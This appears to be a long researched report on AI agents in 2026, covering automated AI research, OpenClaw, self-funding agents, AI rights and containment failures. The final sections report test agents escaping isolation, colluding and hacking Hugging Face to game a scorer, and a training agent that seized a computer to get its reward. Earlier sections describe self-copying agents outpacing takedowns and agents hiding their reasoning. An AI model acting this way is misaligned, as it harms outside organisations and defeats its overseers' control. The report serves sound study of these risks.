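Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55% of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Part of that went to serving customers, and part was available for research and training. The business roughly broke even, with an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year and an operating profit in the second quarter. In *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) reported a net loss of $80.7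 billion, but most of this came from a $72.4 billion accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.

Sales have paid for most of Anthropic's spending so far. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. It has therefore used only about $10 billion of their money, while its revenue from 2023 to mid-2026 was about $21 billion. Revenue from coding agents may also have helped it raise the unspent money by showing investors that people will pay for its models.

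But Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing than it can pay for from current sales. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its commitments at $441 billion, Kahawatungu counts about $637 billion in named contracts, and Mowshowitz arrives at roughly $800 billion. Even the lowest figure is more than nine years of revenue at the second-quarter 2026 rate, and Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to give its agents more connections, because they increase how much each customer uses.

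Use can also improve a model more directly. Sacra points out that Claude Code gives Anthropic a large group of developers who constantly provide feedback. If many developers reject an agent's changes to database code, its makers know to train it on that next. They can then build a practice environment, such as a copy of a software project with a broken database and tests that pass only if the agent repairs it.

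The share of training material that comes from customers is unknown, and contracts may forbid a developer to train on a customer's code. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public figures on what AI companies spend on data. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most progress in training methods is really progress in data. If he is right, the feedback and practice environments may be worth more to a developer than the fees.

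### Agents that do AI research

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged by June 2026, up from low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The chart in *RSI Is the New AGI* shows code output per Anthropic employee rising to as much as eight times its earlier level.

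Producing eight times as much code does not necessarily lead to eight times as much progress. In Demirer's study, developers who used interactive agents also produced about eight times as many lines as before, but they published only 20% more releases. Anthropic's engineers may be better at using their own product, but the company has not published a measure of finished research that would show this.

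Anthropic's test of research decisions is more informative because it concerns judgement. The company compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers on AI projects. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and that Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing well between known options is easier than thinking of a good new experiment.

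OpenAI has also increased its use of agents in research. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company chart reproduced by Willison shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The steepest rise began in late July, which Willison guesses is when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending suggests that OpenAI finds agents useful, but neither figure measures what the agents produced.

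All of these figures come from the companies, which sell coding agents and want investors to believe that progress will continue. Honest staff can also misjudge how much an agent helps them. In a trial by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025. METR later found some signs of a speed-up with newer tools, but considered this evidence unreliable.

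### How strong is the feedback loop?

If better models speed up AI research and the research produces better models, progress could accelerate without more researchers or more computing power for training. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Two of them work at METR and wrote in a note on its website (METR, 2026) that they want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to grow faster than they have so far.

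Their model multiplies the strengths of three links in the loop. Progress accelerates by itself if

r × e × c > 1

The values r, c and e are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The value r measures how much training methods improve when research effort rises. Methods are twice as good if they produce an equally capable model with half the computation. The value c measures how much the model's capability rises when methods improve, and e measures how much research effort rises when the model becomes more capable.

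The paper sets r to about 1 because research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On this scale c is about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of training methods raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The product then exceeds 1 if e is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

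At exactly that threshold, doubling efficiency would raise the score by 4.5 points, which would double research effort. The extra effort would eventually double efficiency again, and so on. Below the threshold, each round would be smaller than the last.

To estimate where AI companies are now, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff and is very likely too high. Even so, it implies a productivity gain of only 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4).

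At 9% a point, doubling the efficiency of training methods would lead to a further improvement of about 48%, then one of about 25%, and the gains would keep shrinking. Efficiency would end up at nearly five times its starting level, compared with twice from the initial doubling alone. A loop can therefore make AI progress much faster without sustaining an acceleration by itself.

The result depends heavily on rough inputs. Technical workers in one survey believed AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A twofold gain over the 16 points would average only about 4% a point, far below the threshold. But the 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each extra point has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, the loop would already have reached the threshold over those nine points.

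The estimate of r is just as uncertain. One of the cited studies estimates that training methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold to under 8% a point, below the estimate of 9%. But the rapid growth in OpenAI's use of agents suggests that research effort is now growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. The best reading of the evidence is "not yet", though this is uncertain.

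### What could slow or strengthen it

Computing power for experiments is one likely bottleneck in AI research. An agent can write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but running them still requires enough chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of its models. By Amdahl's law, faster programming does little to speed up research when researchers spend most of their time waiting for results.

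Agents may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot can quickly pick the apples within reach, but that doesn't help it get the higher ones. An early burst of discoveries is therefore poor evidence of how many will follow. A new model may reach higher, so progress could come in spurts.

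The easiest gains are probably in work that a computer can check, which is also why programming came first. An agent can try thousands of ways to make a program run faster and keep the best. It is much harder for it to tell whether a new idea for training models will be important in two years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that a narrow acceleration, in fields such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Coding agents could improve very fast while AI for hospitals or building sites improves slowly.

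*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the delay between an improvement and its effect on research. A company has to train and test a new model before its researchers can use it, and they may then need months to learn to use it well. Developers at He's company took about nine months to double their output. Even a strong loop could produce slow growth if the delays are long.

Revenue could strengthen the loop, because a company whose agents sell well can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate holds computing for training fixed, but their fuller model includes this effect, which makes self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach. They did not quantify the effect, and they expect it to work more slowly than improvements in training methods because it requires building chips and data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre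 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Expert forecasts are also consistent with either outcome. In August 2025, METR asked whether growth in effective compute, which combines computing with better methods, would triple its pace by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible because an AI that can build a successor might still lack the chips to do it quickly.

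Companies have a strong incentive to automate AI research if they can. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this the core of its business plan, because the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The risk falls largely on everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a rapid acceleration would leave less time to prepare safeguards and could give one company or government far greater capabilities than any other.

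People who could notice a problem in the research are already reading less of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, but the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The gap disappeared when adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, so a few busy people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

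## Personal agents and agents with money of their own

A company that connects a coding agent to its software usually employs people to handle security, but someone who connects an agent to her own email has no such help. Many people did so anyway in early 2026, using a free program called OpenClaw.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. A trademark problem led him to rename it Moltbot and then OpenClaw, as Raymond (2026) reports in *OpenClaw創設者がOpenAIに参加、次世代AIエージェント開発へ*.

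OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, so the user can send it tasks while away from the computer. The user can choose which language model it uses. Fans use it to keep up with email, deal with insurers and check in for flights, according to iTnews' *OpenClaw founder joins OpenAI*.

These jobs require a lot of access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the user's account logins and files, third-party plugins, and a key that lets the agent use a paid model. These agents can also install new skills from a marketplace or change their own code, so a user who approves an agent's connections today can't be sure what it will be able to do next month.

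Commercial assistants have often had less access to outside services. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports that the assistants most similar to the one it tested run only inside their makers' services. To test OpenClaw on the same tasks, the researchers gave it a mailbox, a Google account and a browser, and wrote the logins for online shops into its memory file.

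OpenClaw had more than 140,000 stars on GitHub by mid-February 2026 and over 360,000 by May, which made it the sixth most-starred project on the site. A star is a kind of bookmark, so these figures measure interest better than use. In July OpenClaw claimed that 4.5 million new "claws" were being created every week, but it didn't make clear what it was counting. That rate would add 234 million claws in a year, so each one probably doesn't represent a new user.

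Steinberger joined OpenAI in February. He wrote in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that he did not want to build another large company. He wanted to make an agent that even his mother could use, which he said would need much more thought about safety. OpenClaw moved to a non-profit foundation with sponsors and full-time staff. He still makes technical decisions for it, according to AI Engineer, while Dave Morin chairs the foundation.

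The project was still active in late 2026. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, simplified installation and changed the security features, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) followed in October. Commercial developers were also entering the market. ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a newsletter, reports that OpenAI announced personal agents called Dots, which stay on permanently and can message their users first.

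### What users wrote about their agents

For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between late January and late April 2026. They used an AI model to find those in which people described their own use, and to label what each writer cared about and whether they got it. This left 73,093 posts.

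People wrote most often about their own freedom to pursue goals (19.9% of posts), whether the agent was dependable (19.8%) and whether they could afford it (14.0%). Only about a tenth of the posts were mainly about what the agent could access, a category that includes security and privacy. Of the posts that reported a consequence, 5,332 were about time and 1,026 about risk. Users who described a benefit often said the agent had freed them from the work, and less often that it had done the work better.

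Some users kept adding connections. One, who could not code, wanted the agent to open programs and search the web by itself. Another was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Users who wrote about risk mostly described access they had granted rather than harm they had suffered, which may be why others found the danger easy to ignore. One warned that the default settings let anyone who found the computer's internet address control the agent. A more cautious user ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files.

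Connections can also cost money when the agent does nothing useful. One user's setup ran 48 automatic checks a day to see whether any work was due. The user gained very little from most of them, but the company that supplied the model charged for them all.

Users were happy to set limits before a job or check the result afterwards, but disliked answering questions in the middle. One asked how to stop a computer from requesting permission for things the user had already told the agent to do. Another's only rule was that the agent could not send anything without a person's approval. This supports Gwern's prediction that people will want to remove approval steps, but also shows that users will keep one if it takes little time.

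The exact percentages are uncertain. People checked the labels only on the sample that Ma and colleagues had used to develop the categories. A few enthusiasts may have written many of the posts, and people who post about a program on Reddit are probably keener on it than most.

### Why individuals grant more access than companies

Convenience is the motive with the best evidence, but companies like saving time too. Private users and companies differ partly in who decides whether to connect an agent. In a large company, the employee who would save an hour usually isn't the person who approves access to customer records, and the company may have to compensate customers if those records leak. A private user both saves the time and approves the access. She can see the hour she saves today, while her data may never be stolen. One Reddit user considering OpenClaw for a business was "afraid to connect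 it to my company's data and tools".

Curiosity was probably important as well, especially at first. Steinberger called OpenClaw his "playground project", and two million people visited its page in a single week, though we can't infer from that number why they came. The 21 values in the Reddit study don't include curiosity, status or fear of falling behind, so we can't use it to estimate how common these motives were.

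There is even less evidence about status. One entrepreneur paid $70 million for a web address and advertised an easier version of OpenClaw during the Super Bowl, although Willison found that visitors could only reserve a username at the time. The entrepreneur evidently expected people to want a place early, but that doesn't show whether they did.

Fear of falling behind plausibly motivates programmers, since some employers have set targets for AI use. Companies that adopted MCP had a clear commercial reason for this fear. A private user who answers her own email doesn't lose customers to a competitor, so the motive is probably weaker outside work.

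Users may also trust an agent more because of its human-like manner. The agent appears in a list of chats next to the user's friends and remembers her preferences between conversations. OpenAI lets users choose a name and a picture for a Dot. But in the Reddit study, fewer than 2% of the posts reporting a consequence were mainly about how much the user relied on the agent. This doesn't rule out the effect, because people may not notice that a friendly manner affects them. A better test would be to give people the same agent with either a friendly or a plain manner and count the permissions they granted.

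Habit could increase access further. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) argues that someone who first asks only for summaries of her messages may gradually stop checking what the agent reads and does. The paper doesn't measure this, but the argument fits the decline in code review at He's software company.

### How employers and governments responded

China's industry ministry warned in early 2026 that badly configured open-source agents could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks, as Outlook Business reports in *Peter Steinberger*. OpenClaw, one such agent, was spreading quickly in China, partly because people could combine it with Chinese models and chat apps. The search company Baidu planned to offer OpenClaw directly in its main phone app, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI «απλώνεται» στην Κίνα μέσω της σύμπραξης με την OpenClaw*. Baidu's plan is compatible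 with the warning, because the ministry objected to poor configuration and a large company can offer to configure the agent for users.

Governments have reasons both to restrict personal agents and to subsidise them. Security officials get the blame for leaks, while industry officials may get credit if local companies lead the market. The same government may therefore support agents in start-ups and keep them out of its own offices.

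Some technology companies run such agents under tight control. OpenAI uses sandboxes, automatic review, monitoring and a separate identity for each agent. Red Hat, which sells software to large organisations, began sponsoring the OpenClaw Foundation in September 2026 and said it wanted to make agents ready for use in companies (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). Red Hat can profit if worried employers buy safer agents instead of using none.

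A small firm can't easily copy OpenAI's precautions, so a ban may be its cheapest option. But a ban is hard to enforce if an employee can forward her work email to an agent at home that the firm doesn't control. An approved agent with limited access may be safer than a ban that many staff ignore.

### Moltbook

On 28 January 2026 Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents. Only agents were supposed to post, comment and vote, but people could read it. A cryptocurrency called MOLT launched alongside it and rose by more than 1,800% within a day. Meta later acquired the forum.

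At first Moltbook could not verify that an agent had written a post. Owners registered their agents by publishing a message on social media, which showed that an account had an owner but not who wrote its posts. In February the site added a test meant to keep people out, but even a perfect test can't detect a person who tells her agent what to post. So no one can reliably say how much of Moltbook people wrote or steered.

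This makes the posts poor evidence of what AI systems want. An agent that publishes a demand for freedom may be following its owner's orders or imitating earlier posts. Moltbook is better evidence of the owners' motives. Connecting an agent to a forum doesn't help its owner with tasks such as answering email, so many owners were probably curious or wanted to be amused, although some may have hoped to profit from the coin.

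Security researchers also reported that the site had exposed users' data. If such a leak includes the keys that agents use to log in, a stranger could post under an agent's name. Even without a leak, the forum is a good place to attempt prompt injection, because agents there read text from thousands of strangers and may hold the passwords to their owners' accounts.

### Agents that hold their own money

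OpenClaw users normally pay their agents' bills, but some developers have tried to build agents that pay their own. An early example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot from 2024 that managed a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a partly independent agent built to generate revenue, and cites a BBC article whose headline called it a crypto millionaire fighting to become a person.

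According to Qu and colleagues, most agents of this kind have only one source of income, typically a meme coin (a digital currency that people buy mainly because it is famous or funny). Such income shows that an AI system can attract attention and that people will pay to share in the excitement, but it is weak evidence that the system can do work anyone would pay for once the excitement ends.

Spore.fun, also launched in 2024, let agents issue coins to pay their costs and produce successors. It runs on processors with a sealed area where an agent can create its own secret keys, which nobody can extract, not even the person who started the agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) says people set up such agents "for a mundane reason: to earn". Some lines of agents survived, others died out, and some found ways to exploit the platform's rules.

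In 2026 Conway Research published Automaton, free software for an agent that creates its own wallet, looks for paid work and buys its own computing power. The agent can edit its own code. If it does well, it can start "child" agents that find their own ways of earning, and if it can't pay its bills, it stops running. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* quotes Automaton's makers as complaining that people had built minds that could think but had "not let them act for themselves". The makers also planned a cloud service for AI agents, so they had a commercial interest in such agents becoming common.

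Automaton has three permanent rules. It must not do harm, it must earn its living honestly, and it may hide its reasoning from strangers. Its creator can inspect its records. COAI Research argues that these rules are too weak, because an agent has to judge what counts as harm or honest work, and one about to run out of money has a reason to judge in its own favour.

The objection is stronger for a population of agents than for one. Suppose half of them refuse to send misleading advertisements, and the other half send them and earn more. The second half can afford more children, so after a few generations most agents will do so too, even if none ever changed its mind. Hanson expected the same kind of selection among uploads, in favour of those who would accept low wages.

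Ordinary companies also cut corners when they are close to bankruptcy, but a court can punish their directors. COAI Research accepts that current versions of Automaton probably can't do serious harm, and reports no tests of how the agents behave when short of money.

### What a self-sovereign agent would need

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that can keep itself running without people. It would have four traits:

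- Operational independence, the ability to do its work without a person supervising each step.
- Resource autonomy, the ability to earn and spend enough to cover its costs.
- Distributed presence, which their paper calls persistence. The agent can move or copy itself between computers, so no single company can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability, the ability to change its methods when prices, rules or defences change.

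An agent can have some of these without the others. OpenClaw can work for hours without supervision, but it stops if its owner switches off the computer or stops paying for the model. An agent that runs on a single rented server and pays its own bills is financially independent, but the server's owner can still shut it down.

To pay its own way, an agent needs an expected revenue, E[R], at least as large as its operating costs over the same period:

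E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

An agent's costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting computers, making payments and repeating failed work. One developer reported that an agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, or at most about 10 cents a post. A company claimed that its model could run for about a dollar an hour, or about $168 for a full week. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would have about $32 left for all its other costs. Judging by these figures, which come from different systems, an agent might break even without earning much.

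Surviving by copying depends on a second condition. The agent has to start working copies faster than other people shut them down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

If an agent starts four copies of itself a week and cloud companies close three, the number of copies grows by one a week. If they close five, the number falls until none are left, however much money the agent has. Cloud companies could therefore contain such an agent without finding every copy at once, as long as they keep closing copies faster than it starts them.

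Earning reliably is probably the harder condition for now. In a 2025 test on freelance projects, a leading agent completed 2.5% to an acceptable standard. Models have improved much since then, so that figure is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. But a self-funding agent also has to avoid expensive mistakes for months, and Qu and colleagues found little evidence that any agent could.

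### Why a developer might give up control

Qu and colleagues argue that even a developer who wants a profit has a reason to build an agent that can keep all its earnings, because independence protects the agent from suspended accounts and changes in a platform's rules. This reason is stronger for a developer whose agent breaks the rules than for an honest one, who can usually keep the account by obeying them.

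The profit motive fits partial independence better than full independence. A developer could have all the copies share a wallet, which he could empty to stop them, or let each copy keep its own wallet and pay him a tax. For example, a copy with $1,500 might keep the first $1,000 and send him 20% of the rest, which is $100, leaving it $1,400 for its own costs and for new copies. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that benefit the developer to appear before fully independent ones.

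A fully independent agent is more likely to come from someone with a different motive, such as a political belief or a wish to experiment or cause harm. Sotala's list of reasons for releasing a confined AI includes several of these. One person with such a motive is enough if the agent can copy itself.

These agents would also make it harder to decide who pays for damage. Courts now hold developers or operators responsible for software, but once an agent has been copied and changed many times, it may be difficult to trace its acts to anyone. The law could treat the agent as a limited kind of legal person that victims could sue and that would have to carry insurance. A developer might then take the profits and leave the agent to pay the fines. Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts seize an agent's funds but also keep the people who profit from it partly liable. Seizing the funds may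 be hard, because nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level. A court might do better to order cloud companies to stop serving the agent.

### The case for giving AI systems autonomy

Some writers think people should give advanced AI systems legal freedoms, an idea Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein explore in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The practical argument concerns a system that is about as capable as a person and has goals its makers didn't intend, whether or not it is conscious.

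Suppose such an AI wants paperclips. If it can't own anything, and its makers will retrain it as soon as they discover this goal, it has a reason to hide the goal or escape. If it can own property and make contracts, it can work for money and buy paperclips openly. It then has something to lose by stealing, and people benefit from its work.

The strongest objection is that lawful income doesn't remove the gain from crime. Suppose the AI could double its wealth through a secret fraud, with a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. On average it would end up with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it started with, so the fraud is worth trying if it cares only about its average wealth. The authorities would have to catch such frauds more than half the time to make honesty the better choice. Whatever the law allows, some AI systems could get more of what they want by secretly breaking it.

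Supporters answer that people also have conflicting goals and mostly live in peace, because theft and fraud usually leave those who commit them worse off. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that wars between rational opponents come from failures to reach a bargain, not simply from different aims. But most people also care what others think of them, and an AI might not. A bargain with an AI that could take what it wanted by force might amount to extortion. The argument for legal freedoms is therefore much stronger for AI systems of roughly human ability than for far more powerful ones.

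Another problem is that copying could drive wages down, as in Hanson's story of the uploaded lawyer. An AI that earns just enough to stay switched on has little property to lose, so property rights give it little reason to obey the law. It might need a minimum wage or a limit on copying, which people would have to enforce on its behalf.

The moral argument begins with the claim that a mind's rights shouldn't depend on whether it is made of cells or silicon. Suppose parents could genetically engineer a child to exist only to serve them, and rewrite any of the child's wishes that got in the way. Most of us would be horrified even if they never hurt the child. If an AI has preferences that matter morally, it is hard to explain why its makers may treat it this way.

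One reply is that nobody knows whether current AI systems have such preferences. Another is that developers have some influence, before an AI exists, over what it will want. If they can make one that doesn't want to steal, perhaps they can make one that doesn't want property either. But a designer who creates a contented servant does much the same thing as the parents in the example, so the second reply won't persuade anyone who objects to the design itself.

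Supporters also argue that people could peacefully lose most of their power to AI systems and still live well. They point to European landowners, many of whom stayed rich even as they lost much of their influence during the Industrial Revolution. This comparison leaves out a danger that COAI Research describes, drawing on a 2025 paper by Kulveit and others on gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI agents filled all these roles, there would be less pressure on anyone to protect the property people still had.

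Some freedoms for AIs would be easier to test than others. A government could let an AI hold a small amount of money in an ordinary bank account, with a person responsible for any damage, and close the account if the trial went badly. The same kind of trial would not work for letting an AI copy itself across the world's computers, because the government might have no way to end it.

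## Test agents that reached real systems, and the pauses of 2026

AI companies have already lost control of tests they expected to keep on their own computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet but had also given them tools and some internal connections, because the tests would have been useless without them.

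### Why the test agents had tools

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a security flaw in a program and write working code that exploits it. Developers need to know this before they release a model so they can decide which safeguards to add. To find the limit of the models' ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its commercial products from helping with attacks. It also let some agents work on a problem for much longer than a customer could.

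To show this skill, a model has to run code, see what goes wrong and try again, not just describe an attack. OpenAI therefore gave agents in its research environment isolated computers, with tools such as a command line, a browser and a way to install software. The software came from an internal store, so the agents did not have to contact the public internet. Some tests allowed no tools, while others needed limited browsing. OpenAI describes these rules as a balance between security and usefulness, based on what it then understood about the danger.

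The isolation failed. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

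Most of the trouble came from tasks that were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An agent with an impossible task could give up or look for a way to cheat, and OpenAI had trained its models not to give up easily.

The two reports disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they were trying to find the answers online, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that prove a task is complete. But they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any code they had obtained dishonestly. In METR's account, they attacked another company mainly to find a way around this check, which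 METR understands OpenAI had never implemented.

METR's explanation is probably the better one, because it comes from the agents' messages and private reasoning. But METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and it describes these agents as often unreliable. Under either explanation, the agents in the attack were trying to get a passing score, not to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

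### How training encouraged it

Removing a connection can teach a model to look for another if its task still needs one. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which referred to files on Google Drive even though OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access. The agent spent a long time looking for a way out. A few days later, an agent that needed a missing file about proteins left a note for any other agent that might have it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

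Some of these workarounds succeeded, and training reinforced them. In one case, OpenAI told an agent to set a particular time for a post on a practice website, but the page had no setting for this. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. In much the same way, Lin and Xu's model had picked up a harmless habit of running code.

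Developers have a commercial reason to build the agents that are hardest to contain, because persistence also makes an agent useful. In July, OpenAI wrote that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of their environment, while a new model often kept trying. A customer who wants a difficult bug fixed overnight will prefer the model that keeps trying. But in ExploitGym, agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

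### The warnings before the break-in

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the internal software store. Staff shut the store down, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

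A longer pause in the tests would certainly have delayed OpenAI's research, whereas harm from continuing them was only a possibility, and much of it would have fallen on other people. OpenAI therefore had an incentive to restart quickly, whether or not anyone there thought about it in these terms.

### Who paid for it

Hugging Face suffered most of the immediate harm. The agents gained administrator control over parts of its systems, downloaded four private code repositories and took private user data. Hugging Face had to close the security holes, rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen passwords and keys.

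Hugging Face had trouble getting help from commercial AI models because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company instead ran a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, on its own hardware to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. The company found no sign that the agents had altered the models and datasets it offers to the public. Such changes could have harmed many of the companies that download them.

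Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI described this more mildly, as limited use of four accounts (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). OpenAI's own customers and products were unaffected. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the outside companies bore a risk from a product they could not have bought.

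Since July, OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a similar problem at Anthropic, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* mentions reports of misbehaviour by Google's AI. The Australian case in the table comes from *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, on the Russian technology site The Geek. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes the September escape, and TNW reported the British tests.

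| Date (2026) | Agents | What they reached | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July | Anthropic's, under test | Three real organisations | A harmful software package ran on 15 systems |
| July | OpenAI's, under test | Hugging Face and accounts on other services | Theft of private code and data, and weeks of repairs |
| Before late October | OpenAI's, in training and testing | Australian government websites | OpenAI apologised for its poor response |
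| September | OpenAI's, in training | An outside chatbot | OpenAI paused its most advanced training |
| September | OpenAI's Astra, tested by the UK AI Security Institute | Simulated targets only | Attacks that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs |

The British result is different because the test could not harm anyone outside it. The institute had switched off Astra's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the figure does not measure how often the commercial version would do the same. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such attacks in only 6.3% of runs, which suggests that the problem was not disappearing as models improved.

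### When a harmful connection is still worth making

Economists call a loss that falls on outsiders an external cost. Suppose a connection is worth 10 to its owner, and the expected loss from accidents is 2 for the owner and 15 for everyone else. The owner expects to gain 10 − 2 = 8, so it makes the connection. But the total for everyone, including the owner, is 10 − 2 − 15 = −7. An owner that ignores losses to others will make this choice even if it isn't reckless or mistaken about the risk.

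If the owner were liable for all the harm to outsiders, it would expect to lose 7 from this connection and would not make it. It might still make a safer one. Suppose safeguards that cost 3 would reduce the owner's expected loss to 0.5 and the outsiders' to 3. Without liability, the owner would not add them, because it would be spending 3 to save 1.5. With full liability, the safeguards would save the owner 13.5, and the safer connection would still be worth 10 − 3 − 0.5 − 3 = 3.5.

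Safeguards of this kind seem to exist. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary tests in which its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they used the harness and instructions from its commercial products. It also says that the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are the company's own and were made with hindsight, and a test of what a model can do without commercial safeguards can't simply leave them on. Monitoring avoids this problem because it doesn't have to limit what the agent can do.

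For liability to work, victims have to find out who harmed them. If the owner pays only with probability p, it will still make the original connection unless 2 + 15p is more than 10, which requires p to be above 8/15, or about 53%. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and reported it to the police, but it did not know whose agents were responsible until OpenAI contacted it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI did so within days of Hugging Face's public disclosure. A smaller company might never have noticed the attack, let alone traced it to a particular developer.

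A court would also have to decide how much care a developer owes to strangers. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent matters a great deal in a criminal case, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the repairs.

### Audits and insurance

Independent audits could make a developer's mistakes more likely to come to light. METR wants outside investigators to find out which models were involved in an incident, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also look for the training that caused the behaviour and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

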